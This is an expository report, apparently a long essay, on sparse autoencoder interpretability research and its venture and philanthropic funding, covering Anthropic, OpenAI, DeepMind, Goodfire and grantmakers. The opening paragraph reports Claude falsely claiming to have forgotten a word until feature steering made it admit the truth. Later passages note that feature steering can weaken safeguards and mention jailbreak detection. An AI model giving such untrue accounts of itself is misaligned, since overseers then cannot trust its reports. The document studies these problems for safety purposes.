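These examples show that the features can cause bad behaviour, but using them to prevent it is harder. One case study came closer to a safety application. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it has no means of doing, and Claude claimed to have forgotten it. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers set that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. But this was one prompt, chosen because it reliably produced an untrue answer, and the researchers did not measure how often either feature would detect or correct other untruths.

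Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful. They also pointed out that a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar, so having a feature for deception does not mean that the model deceives people.

Templeton and colleagues made a limited comparison between SAE features and linear probes, which take less compute to build. In a few cases, they built a probe from the handful of examples they had used to find a feature, by subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other. They couldn't interpret the probes from the text that activated them, and most of the probes failed to steer Claude as intended, even where the feature had worked. This was encouraging for SAEs, but a probe built from a few examples is a weak baseline, and they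 accepted that the advantage might not matter in practice.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" (May 2024) suggests that the stronger argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that they can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for. A researcher building a probe for lies, for example, would probably not have started with the internal-conflict feature. Once a dictionary has been trained, searching it for another concept is also quick, whereas each new probe may need its own set of examples. Both advantages could appeal to a company selling interpretability tools, if the features were reliable enough.

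### Golden Gate Claude and the press

Later in the week the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version was available for 24 hours. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and its response to a request for a love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

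For the demonstration, Anthropic changed the strength of one feature while the model ran. It had not told Claude to pretend to be a bridge or trained it on extra text about bridges. The result was funny, but it also supported the claim that the feature helped produce Claude's answers.

Anthropic called the intervention behind Golden Gate Claude "a precise, surgical change". It involved a single feature, but it made the bridge appear in answers to most questions, including unrelated ones. A business that wanted to correct one fault in a model would need the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same, which did not happen here. Anthropic also wrote that the result made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models "really work". The paper was more guarded, describing superposition as a useful theory that researchers had not tested very much.

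Some of the press coverage was as cautious as the paper. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the New York Times article under the headline *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), and the photo caption mentioned clues that could possibly help prevent misuse. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* went further, reporting hope that AI companies would "soon have much more control over their creations" and attributing the view to Jacob Andreas, a professor at MIT. Templeton and colleagues had given no timetable for such control and had repeatedly warned readers not to infer too much.

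Accounts also differed on how many concepts Anthropic had found. GZERO Media reported 10 million. In a Wired article, reposted as nhac.vn's *AI Is a Black Box*, the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson spoke of about 17 million. The largest dictionary had about 12 million living features. Because the three dictionaries overlap and larger ones split concepts more finely, none of these numbers is a count of the ideas in Claude. They gave non-specialists a sense of scale, but a funder who knew the work only from news reports could easily have mistaken them for a nearly complete count.

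### What other laboratories confirmed

OpenAI published a comparable result on 6 June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the others to zero, instead of penalising the features' total strength. In the colour example, keeping only the strongest feature would leave red at 0.9, because no penalty would push it lower. This change removed the cause of shrinkage and, together with changes to the training, left only 7 percent of the features dead.

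Their most useful contribution was a stricter test of how much an SAE misses. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. Earlier papers had compared the damage from the replacement with the damage from deleting the activations completely. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent by that standard, but deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Bricken and colleagues' 79 percent uses the same kind of baseline, although they deleted a less essential part of their model, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

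Gao and colleagues also warned that a description of a feature can seem right because it is too broad. They cited a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test may give a high score to the description "the word stop", even though the feature doesn't activate on most uses of that word. Such mistakes become more serious as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. A large fraction of the GPT-4 feature activations they sampled at random did not yet have a clear single meaning. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's public announcement, kept some of this caution, describing features as patterns "that we hope are human interpretable".

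In August, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of SAEs for every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and some layers of the larger 27B. These SAEs set any feature below a learned threshold to zero and leave stronger ones unchanged, which is another way to avoid shrinkage. *Gemma Scope* was meant to help researchers outside industry, who could seldom afford to train a full set of SAEs. It made it much easier for them to check what the method could do.

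The researchers behind these results had closer ties than their employers did. Cunningham co-wrote Anthropic's May 2024 paper, Alex Tamkin co-wrote both Anthropic papers, and Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on Gemma Scope. All four had benefited from the early philanthropic grants, which had evidently helped to train people whom the large laboratories then hired. Gao and colleagues also thanked several Anthropic researchers for feedback or discussions. Because of this overlap, the field shared many assumptions, but OpenAI trained its SAE on its own model with its own code, so its result still replicated the central technical claim.

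By the summer of 2024, at least three teams had extracted recognisable features from language models, and two had done so on leading commercial models. Larger dictionaries generally scored better on the available measures. The apostrophe experiment independently supported the causal claim, as did OpenAI's finding that removing one feature in the much smaller GPT-2 affected relatively few of the model's possible next words. Nobody had replicated Anthropic's findings about deception or dangerous content in Claude, because only Anthropic had access to the model's activations.

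None of these papers tested whether an SAE could improve safety by reliably detecting lies, blocking dangerous requests or predicting how a model would behave in a new situation, or whether it could do so better than a well-built probe. Most of those tests came later. An investor or donor in mid-2024 had good evidence that SAEs could find meaningful features in large models and that changing those features changed the models' behaviour. Anyone who funded interpretability because they expected it to make AI safer, or expected companies to buy it, was still extrapolating from that evidence.

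## Goodfire and the first venture rounds, June 2024 to April 2025

Eric Ho wanted to start an AI safety company before anyone had shown that dictionary learning worked on a large language model. He had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that had raised about $80 million and had roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers. He left in 2023 because he worried about catastrophic risks from AI. That December, two months after Anthropic's first dictionary-learning paper, he posted a list of business ideas on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

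Ho (2023) argued in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that a company could grow much faster than a nonprofit because donations would not limit its growth, though he acknowledged that any one venture-backed company has a fairly low chance of success. He guessed that businesses would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. His ideas included services for testing, attacking, auditing and monitoring language models.

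A commenter from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warned that such a company might drift away from research. When product and research competed for staff, investors and the pressure to grow would push the company to favour the product, and each decision would be easy to justify at the time. Ho agreed that the choice of investors mattered. Apollo later became one of the first users of his company's product.

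### The founders and the seed round

Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's founding engineer and later its head of AI, also left in 2023 and joined Ho. Tom McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 for South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to work on next. According to Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups, McGrath wanted to make interpretability "useful" by starting a company, and met Ho and Balsam after writing a document that closely matched their views. The three founded Goodfire in June 2024.

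Templeton and colleagues had published their results on Claude 3 Sonnet weeks earlier, on 21 May. All three founders had already left their jobs by then, so the results can't have prompted them to leave. The results may partly explain why the company started with SAEs, and they were probably still recent when the founders talked to investors.

Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round on 15 August. According to *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. Menlo Ventures, Work-Bench, Mythos Ventures, South Park Commons, Bluebirds Capital, Juniper Ventures and a few individuals also took part. The sum was slightly more than the roughly $6 million that philanthropists had put into the whole field in the two years before Anthropic's first paper.

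Some of these investors already knew the founders. McGrath belonged to South Park Commons. Work-Bench writes in *Goodfire raises $150M Series B to advance the frontier of AI interpretability* that it had known Ho for years and had backed RippleMatch, where he was chief technology officer. Neither firm needed Anthropic's papers as a reason to meet with Goodfire. Menlo invested through the Anthology Fund, which it had launched with Anthropic a month earlier.

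Lightspeed's *Goodfire* (2024) cited recent scientific results from "major AI labs" and compared the planned product to the software programmers use to write and debug code. Engineers can fix an ordinary program by changing one line, but to fix a language model they have to retrain it, which can affect everything else it does, or keep rewording the prompt. Goodfire's product would let them find, label and directly edit the concepts inside a model.

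### From a demonstration to Ember

In September 2024, Goodfire released a public demonstration that let users chat with Llama-3-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, while turning its features up and down. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how Goodfire trained the sparse autoencoder. It used the standard loss and, except for the weight of the penalty, took its settings from an update that Anthropic's researchers had published in April. Goodfire's researchers knew about newer designs, including OpenAI's, but worried that some of the resulting features were active too often, and did not want to delay the release to investigate.

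Goodfire's main change was to train on activations from a large collection of chatbot conversations, because features learned from ordinary web text worked less well in chat. The researchers suspected that many of the features that control a model's behaviour are active on the special markers that structure a conversation, which web pages don't contain. Goodfire then used Claude to label each feature from examples that activated it. Some of the most influential features got poor labels, which described the punctuation or markers on which the features were active instead of the information they carried.

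Goodfire's software steers the model by changing the strength of a feature, rebuilding the activations, and adding back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the example of three colours packed into two neurons, the SAE read the activations (0.9, 0.1) as red at 0.9, with (0, 0.1) left over. If a user turns green up from 0 to 1, the software adds the green direction, (−0.5, 0.87), and restores the leftover, so the next layer receives (0.4, 0.97). Restoring the leftover keeps out the SAE's reconstruction errors, which had made GPT-4 much worse at predicting text in OpenAI's test. But users can't adjust the leftover, because no feature describes it.

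Goodfire capped each feature at the highest strength it had observed, whereas Anthropic had pushed the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum. Within Goodfire's range, some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Users could usually add a behaviour with one feature, but to suppress a behaviour they often had to turn down several near-duplicate features together. That is awkward for a business because many customers would want to stop a model from doing something.

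In December, Goodfire turned the demonstration into a paid service called Ember. Customers' own programs could send it requests through an API, and it supported Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Customers could describe the behaviour they wanted and let Ember choose which features to adjust and by how much. They could also search the feature labels directly, or supply one set of conversations showing behaviour they wanted and another showing behaviour they didn't, and see which features best separated the two.

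In one Goodfire demonstration, the software checked for features that signal a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into answering a harmful request, and strengthened a refusal feature when it found them. Goodfire reported much better resistance to jailbreaks with no loss of performance or speed. In another demonstration, a classifier judged the sentiment of financial text with 75 percent accuracy using only three features, for business expansion, gradual improvement and partial ownership stakes. Goodfire compared this approach with prompting and retraining a model, but not with a linear probe, an obvious alternative that needs little compute.

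Steering can weaken a model's safeguards as easily as strengthen them. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features for dangerous and explicit content, and let safety researchers apply for access to them. It also worked with Haize Labs, which looks for weaknesses in AI models, on using features to provoke bad behaviour.

The most informative test of Ember's side effects involved pirates. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, asked the larger model about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate:

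| Steering strength | Style | Facts about the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech | Not yet a reported problem |
| 0.6 | Full pirate speech | Mostly right, except the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Full pirate speech | Many wrong, some in nautical units such as knots |
| 1.4 | Still scored highly | All wrong |

Claude graded the answers on coherence and on how well they achieved the pirate style, and still gave high marks when every fact was wrong. A customer who relied on automated grading could have missed the errors. McGrath and colleagues also found that steering works better with small, very sparse dictionaries from the middle of a model, while classifiers probably need larger ones from nearer the beginning or end. A single SAE was therefore unlikely to be best for both uses Goodfire was advertising.

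Ember largely offered Anthropic's published method as a service, on models that Anthropic didn't own. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* names Anthropic's April update as the starting point for the design. Golden Gate Claude had demonstrated feature steering seven months before Ember's launch. Goodfire contributed the chat data, the search tools and the computing infrastructure.

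Some of the credit for the method belongs to Lee Sharkey, who had worked on SAEs at Conjecture in 2022 and had joined Goodfire by April 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview from later that year, Ho credits Sharkey's group with pioneering SAEs for language models and Anthropic with popularising them.

Goodfire made the SAEs behind Ember free to download in January 2025, so its customers were paying mainly for convenience and computing power. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who ran the larger model continuously at that limit would have paid about $137 a day, or $50,000 a year. A hundred such customers would have brought in $5 million a year. Large clients may have negotiated other terms, but at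 these prices Ember could not have been the main reason to value the company in the hundreds of millions.

The reported use of Goodfire's tools was mostly for research. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries used them at a hackathon in November 2024. According to Contrary Research, hundreds of researchers were using Ember by August 2025 and the number of tokens was nearly tripling every month, but it doesn't give the starting volume. Goodfire named three early partners: the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Goodfire retired its SAE demonstration and API in February 2026, the same month it announced a $150 million Series B in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

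### A DNA model and a reasoning model

Feature steering competes with prompting, which is free. A customer who wants a chatbot to be more concise can ask it to be. A model trained only on DNA can't follow such instructions, so Goodfire had a better chance in biology of offering something that prompting couldn't.

In February 2025 Goodfire announced work on Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit research organisation Arc Institute. Evo 2 can process a sequence of a million DNA letters. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes an SAE trained on the 26th of the 32 layers in the model's smaller version. This time Goodfire used a variant of OpenAI's method instead of Anthropic's. The SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of inputs, so some positions in a sequence can have more active features than others.

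Many of the features matched elements that biologists already annotate in genomes, such as protein-coding regions and viral DNA left behind in bacteria. Others were active on DNA that codes for the parts of a protein that fold into helices or sheets. Goodfire measured how well the features lined up with standard annotations, which is a stronger test than asking Claude whether a label fits. A later study, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, found Evo 2's SAE features more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests.

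Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, as saying that the tools had extracted "novel biological concepts". However, the examples Goodfire had highlighted in February were concepts biologists already knew, which are the right ones for checking the method. Goodfire had only early signs that it could steer Evo 2 towards new protein structures, and found this considerably more complex than steering a language model.

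On 15 April 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire trained one on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics. R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the largest model in Ember, so a start-up could evidently train SAEs on very large models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for behaviours such as backtracking, in which R1 abandons one line of reasoning and tries another.

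R1 was harder to steer than earlier models. Goodfire couldn't steer it by turning up a feature at the beginning of its reasoning, and had to wait until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", perhaps because these openings were so common in training that R1 treats them as part of the question. When the researchers turned some features up too far, R1 returned to its original behaviour, and became incoherent only if they went further. They hadn't studied either effect systematically, but they warned that a reasoning model might counteract an attempt to suppress dishonest answers in a similar way.

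Goodfire acknowledged in the same post that SAEs had "a number of known limitations" and did not solve the central problem of interpretability. The claims made around its fundraising were bolder. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) called Goodfire the only laboratory able to interpret R1, although Goodfire had claimed only to have produced the first public SAEs for such a model and early results from them. Ho told Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, that researchers had mostly resolved superposition, and predicted that they would fully decode neural networks by 2028.

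### The Series A and Anthropic's share

Two days after releasing the R1 work, Goodfire announced its $50 million Series A. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Goodfire listed Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons among the other investors. Contrary Research gives the valuation as $200 million, which means the investors bought a quarter of the company if that figure includes the new money, or a fifth if it doesn't.

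AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts Anthropic's investment at $1 million, which would be 2 percent of the round and about half a percent of Goodfire. Anthropic had more than $8 billion in backing by then.

Accounts differ on where the $1 million came from. AIM Research says it came through the Anthology Fund, which Menlo Ventures finances, so the money might not have been Anthropic's. Menlo says Anthropic joined the round, making its first direct investment in another company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* also cites a report by The Information that this was Anthropic's first investment in another start-up. Menlo ran the fund and led the round, so its account is probably right. AIM Research may have confused Anthropic's investment with Menlo's seed money, which did come through the fund.

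Goodfire could easily have found another $1 million elsewhere. The public endorsement from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was probably worth more to it.

Menlo's financial stake in Anthropic was far larger than Anthropic's in Goodfire. According to the market-data site CryptoRank, Menlo joined Anthropic's $450 million round in 2023 and led a $750 million round in 2024. In July 2024, Menlo Ventures (2024) announced the Anthology Fund, a $100 million programme for start-ups that build on Anthropic's technology. Menlo supplies the money. According to Anthropic, the start-ups also get access to its products and research, and $25,000 of credit for using its models.

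Goodfire was one of the fund's first investments and the first to go on to raise a Series A. It was a slightly odd choice for a fund meant to encourage the use of Claude, because Ember ran on Meta's models. But Goodfire used Claude to label features and grade steering, and safety tools were among the fund's five main areas.

Menlo Ventures, which led Goodfire's Series A, owned part of Anthropic and had first backed Goodfire through a fund it ran with Anthropic. Menlo's and Anthropic's decisions to invest in Goodfire were therefore not independent. There was nothing improper about this, and Menlo could probably get a better-informed opinion on interpretability from Anthropic than from almost anyone else.

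Goodfire had also strengthened its team by the time of the Series A. Besides Sharkey, it had recruited Nick Cammarata, who had advised the company at the seed stage and had earlier started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah. Investors could now buy equity in a company that employed several of the field's best-known researchers, which had been almost impossible while those researchers worked for large laboratories and nonprofits.

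### Other companies

At least three other start-ups raised private money for interpretability at around this time:

| Company | Sum | Date | Lead investor | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire (seed) | $7 million | August 2024 | Lightspeed | Dictionary learning on existing models |
| Goodfire (Series A) | $50 million | April 2025 | Menlo Ventures | Dictionary learning and other interpretability research |
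| Guide Labs | $9.3 million | November 2024 or later | Initialized Capital | New models designed to be interpretable |
| Tilde | $8 million | Announced July 2025 | Khosla Ventures | Dictionary learning, then tools for efficient training |
| Wisent | £250,000 to £500,000 | By August 2025 | Entrepreneur First and Transpose (no lead named) | Filters built from contrasting examples |

Guide Labs raised the most of the three and had the least to do with Anthropic's papers. According to Y Combinator's *Guide Labs*, the company builds new models that can explain their reasoning, rather than analyzing existing ones. Guide Labs announced that Initialized Capital had led its seed round, with Y Combinator and several other firms taking part. The date of the round is uncertain, because the company profile *Guide Labs* gives November 2024, but Chowdhry (2025), in *Guide Labs*, reported it in December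 2025, together with an interpretable language model of 8 billion parameters. If Guide Labs succeeds, customers could need dictionary learning less, because they could buy a model that was understandable from the start.

Tilde was Goodfire's closest rival. One week before Ember came out, Tilde released Sieve, a set of tools for controlling models with SAEs, which it used to improve code generation for a company called Benchify, according to Simplify. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Tilde Research News & Updates* lists researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic among the investors in Tilde's seed round. Simplify dates the announcement of the round to July 2025, after Goodfire's Series A, though Tilde may have received the money earlier. Tilde has since published software that makes large models faster and cheaper to train.

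Wisent, which started in 2025, compares a model's activations on contrasting sets of examples and uses the difference to change the model's behaviour. This method is closer to a linear probe than to an SAE. According to Contrary Research, it needs only a small dataset and takes minutes to deploy, but doesn't produce a map of the model's other concepts. Contrary Research also names Reticular, which applies SAEs to protein models, as a competitor to Goodfire. Leap Labs set out to build an interpretability business before any of these companies, with $425,000 in grants.

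Goodfire raised $57 million in two rounds, about three quarters of the total for the four startups. Guide Labs, Tilde and Wisent raised about $18 million combined, and of those three, only Tilde had built its early products on dictionary learning. Investors had never put this much money into interpretability outside the big laboratories.

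## Philanthropic grants for interpretability, October 2023 to 2026

Venture investors put $57 million into Goodfire between August 2024 and April 2025. Philanthropic funding grew much less. Open Philanthropy's main interpretability grants after Anthropic's first dictionary-learning paper total $6.8 million, and the largest covers four years of work:

| Recipient | Sum | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
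| EleutherAI, for Nora Belrose | $2,642,273 over four years (November 2023) | Several methods, including dictionary learning |
| Northeastern University | $1,095,017 (May 2024) | Several methods, including dictionary learning |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | $737,000 over two years (September 2024) | Causal tests of proposed explanations |
| Stanford University, for Christopher Potts | $743,500 (April 2025) | Causal tests of proposed explanations |
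| Timaeus | $1,557,000 in two grants | Singular learning theory |

EleutherAI is a nonprofit that develops open language models, and Belrose's team there later trained SAEs and labeled their features automatically. EleutherAI's grant came a month after Anthropic's paper. Open Philanthropy was probably already considering the grant when the paper appeared, since it later aimed to decide on full proposals within about two months. Sam Marks, in David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern, helped develop a way to improve a classifier by finding the features it relies on and deleting the irrelevant ones.

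The other three recipients mostly worked on something else. Geiger and Potts are known for a method that tests a guess about the algorithm a model is running. The researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the guess predicts. An SAE neither requires nor tests such a guess. The grant to Geiger's group also paid for open course materials and a mentoring programme, according to Open Philanthropy. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training data and a network's design affect what it learns. Open Philanthropy gave it money for operating expenses.

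About $3.7 million went to two groups that used dictionary learning extensively, though not exclusively. Open Philanthropy had put roughly $4.7 million into interpretability in the 18 months before Anthropic's paper. Its later grants were individually larger, but the total is not evidence that the paper transformed its giving.

One grant was for dictionary learning alone. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for AI safety comms strategy & career transition support* lists $4,000 for Tom McGrath to train open-source SAEs in May 2024. He is apparently the Tom McGrath who co-founded Goodfire a month later.

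### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy made a much larger offer. It expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, nearly three times the original total for its 2021 call, and had more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million, and applicants could start with 300 words. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with stars marking the ones the funder most favoured and daggers marking those where it would be hard to persuade.

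| Group of research areas | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Model transparency was the largest group of research areas, but Open Philanthropy was more interested in research that tries to make models misbehave. The contrast looked even starker in the shorter announcement that Open Philanthropy (2025) posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. That version has six stars instead of eight, no daggers, and no star under model transparency. This was probably a formatting slip, because the full call and its detailed guide both star one of the transparency areas.

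That area was "applications of white-box techniques". White-box techniques use a model's weights or activations, whereas black-box techniques, such as prompting, use only its inputs and outputs. The guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), asked for projects that put white-box techniques to practical use, such as steering a model, finding inputs that make it misbehave, or removing dangerous knowledge. Every project had to compare its method with the strongest black-box alternative. Open Philanthropy pointed to an experiment by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, in which steering with SAE features reduced bias no better than prompting. It also welcomed research into why current techniques fail.

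Open Philanthropy's favourite transparency topic was, in effect, a test of whether interpretability is useful. The funder knew about Anthropic's disappointing results as well as its successes, and used both to set the terms of its grants.

Open Philanthropy took a similar position on dictionary learning. It called the method "a significant breakthrough" for finding what a model represents, but listed several problems. Some concepts may not be simple directions in activation space; the days of the week, for instance, can form a circle. SAEs also make reconstruction errors that seem to matter to how the model works, and these don't appear to go away with scale. It was unclear how many features have only one meaning, and a feature may not be the smallest unit the model uses.

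Applicants in this area had to name the weakness of dictionary learning they wanted to address. Open Philanthropy preferred substantially new methods to small changes to SAEs, which many researchers were already working on. It suggested, for example, looking for concepts that are present in most text. An SAE's sparsity penalty discourages features that are active on most text, so the SAE may miss such a concept or split it into many narrow features. Open Philanthropy also suggested taking apart the model's weights instead of its activations.

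Open Philanthropy also warned that probes can detect a property that the model doesn't represent. A researcher can check for this by training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels or on a suitably randomised model. If the probe still does well, its performance reflects the probe more than the model.

The call included benchmarks because interpretability researchers disagreed about how to measure progress. One kind of benchmark tests whether an interpretability method can recover a known algorithm from a network built to run it. Researchers can then check the method's result against a correct answer, which Templeton and colleagues lacked when they judged Claude's features. But an existing benchmark of this kind gave each step of the algorithm its own part of the network, so it couldn't test whether a method can separate computations that share a part. Open Philanthropy suggested training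 networks to run many algorithms at once, which would be more realistic.

The transparency area that Open Philanthropy marked with a dagger was the design of new, more understandable models. Open Philanthropy thought this idea had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and admitted that it might not have the expertise to recognise a good proposal. Guide Labs had raised $9.3 million from venture investors for roughly this purpose. Both kinds of funder can be right, since a venture fund needs only a few large successes and a grantmaker with limited staff has to choose what to investigate.

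Open Philanthropy had staff who could judge the technical arguments themselves. MATS's guide *Coefficient Giving* describes one of its programme officers, Jake Mendel, as a former research scientist at Apollo Research and cites his work on the geometry of features. A funder with such staff has less need to rely on a laboratory's fame, but Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had favoured areas its evaluators knew.

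The call's effect on interpretability is much less clear. If the money had been divided in proportion to the number of research areas, about $13 million would have gone to model transparency, but the stars suggest a lower figure. One grant definitely came from the call. According to Good Ventures, Redwood Research received $1.1 million to work with outside researchers on topics related to the call. Redwood is now best known for AI control, which seeks ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, so not all of the grant can be counted as interpretability funding. Stanford's grant came in the month applications closed, but the timing alone doesn't show that it came from the call.

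### Schmidt Sciences, public money and small grants

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, set even narrower terms in 2026. Its pilot programme for interpretability offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project, for one to three years. The foundation wanted methods to detect deception in language models and steer them away from it. It defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Interpretability suits this problem because a tester who sees only a model's answer can't easily tell a lie from a mistake.

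Successful methods had to outperform ones that don't need access to the model's weights. Schmidt Sciences considered supervised probes the best existing way to detect deception, and excluded research on improving SAEs unless it measured the effect on monitoring or steering. It also invited evidence that ordinary retraining consistently beats steering based on interpretability. Universities and nonprofit research organisations could apply, but companies such as Goodfire were not listed as eligible.

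The pilot could lead to "a significantly larger investment" if it showed meaningful progress. Applications closed in May and decisions were due in the summer, but by 1 November the foundation had announced no awards, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The head of its AI safety programme had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. Schmidt Sciences had a larger source of money for related work, a call on trustworthy AI with grants of up to $5 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). Manifund lists no awards from that call either.

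The US National Science Foundation has supported shared equipment for researchers through its National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern under Bau. The Fabric runs large open models and lets researchers elsewhere read and change the activations. This helps university teams whose modest grants may pay for salaries but not for computers big enough to run the models they want to study. Schmidt Sciences is now working with Bau and the Fabric on a competition between teams of interpretability researchers.

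The National Science Foundation also runs AI Forge with DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund university-led research on interpretability, control and reliability. Second-cycle awards are worth about $1.5 million for one year, according to Manifund, which is more than Northeastern received from Open Philanthropy in 2024.

Much smaller grants have sometimes funded useful tools. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up SAE features and the text that activates them. Its first funding was $2,500 in July 2023 from Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, who make small grants to safety projects. They separately gave Joseph Bloom $25,000, which helped him release SAE Lens, a software library for training and studying SAEs. Both grants came before Anthropic's paper, and researchers now use both tools widely.

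The Long-Term Future Fund, the usual source of such small grants, has since shrunk. It had supported Bloom, Hoagy Cunningham and Arthur Conmy early in their work on interpretability. Across all subjects, it gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and Manifund reports that it closed in August 2026. Other funders now make small grants, including BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in all. The average was about $7,000, enough for a short project but not for six months of full-time research.

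### Interpretability's share of safety grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

The share for interpretability depends on which grants count. A strict rule counts only grants whose main stated purpose is to study how models work internally. Under that rule, and assuming both Timaeus grants fall in 2024 or 2025, the main grants from those two years total $4.1 million, or 0.8 percent of what the funder committed. This is a minimum because it leaves out smaller grants, training programmes, and general support for organisations that do some interpretability work. But even if the true figure were five times as high, it would be only 4 percent.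 About a quarter of the named recipients in the 2021 call had worked on interpretability.

A reliable share for 2026 is impossible to calculate from the funder's public grants database. By mid-October, it listed 75 grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund for the year, worth $240.6 million. Manifund found that three announced grants were missing, and they were worth at least as much again:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will scale up what Coefficient Giving calls rigorous alignment research
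- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research
- $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety

Coefficient Giving also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. None of these grants is mainly for interpretability, though some of the money may fund interpretability work. Resolution's grant is about 24 times as large as the five interpretability grants since October 2023 combined.

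Doubts about SAEs may be one reason for the gap, but the way Coefficient Giving works probably matters too. It says staff time is the main limit on its growth. More than half of all the grants over $20 million it has made for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. A busy grantmaker can commit far more money by backing one large organisation than by investigating dozens of university projects. Interpretability also has other sources of money. Goodfire's Series A was larger than the whole $40 million call, and the big laboratories pay for their own teams, so a funder looking for neglected work could value interpretability highly and still give it little.

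### Money from the AI companies' success

Philanthropy could soon have much more to spend. If Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market as planned, their founders, staff and investors will be able to sell shares, and some will give away the proceeds. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that if donors spent 10 percent of their assets a year, annual giving would rise by roughly $40 billion, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations.

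This projection covers all American philanthropy, not just AI safety. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so the extra money would be about 6 percent of that total. Fortune also cites a lower estimate from Forbes of roughly $300 billion for philanthropy over several years. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient Giving would receive.

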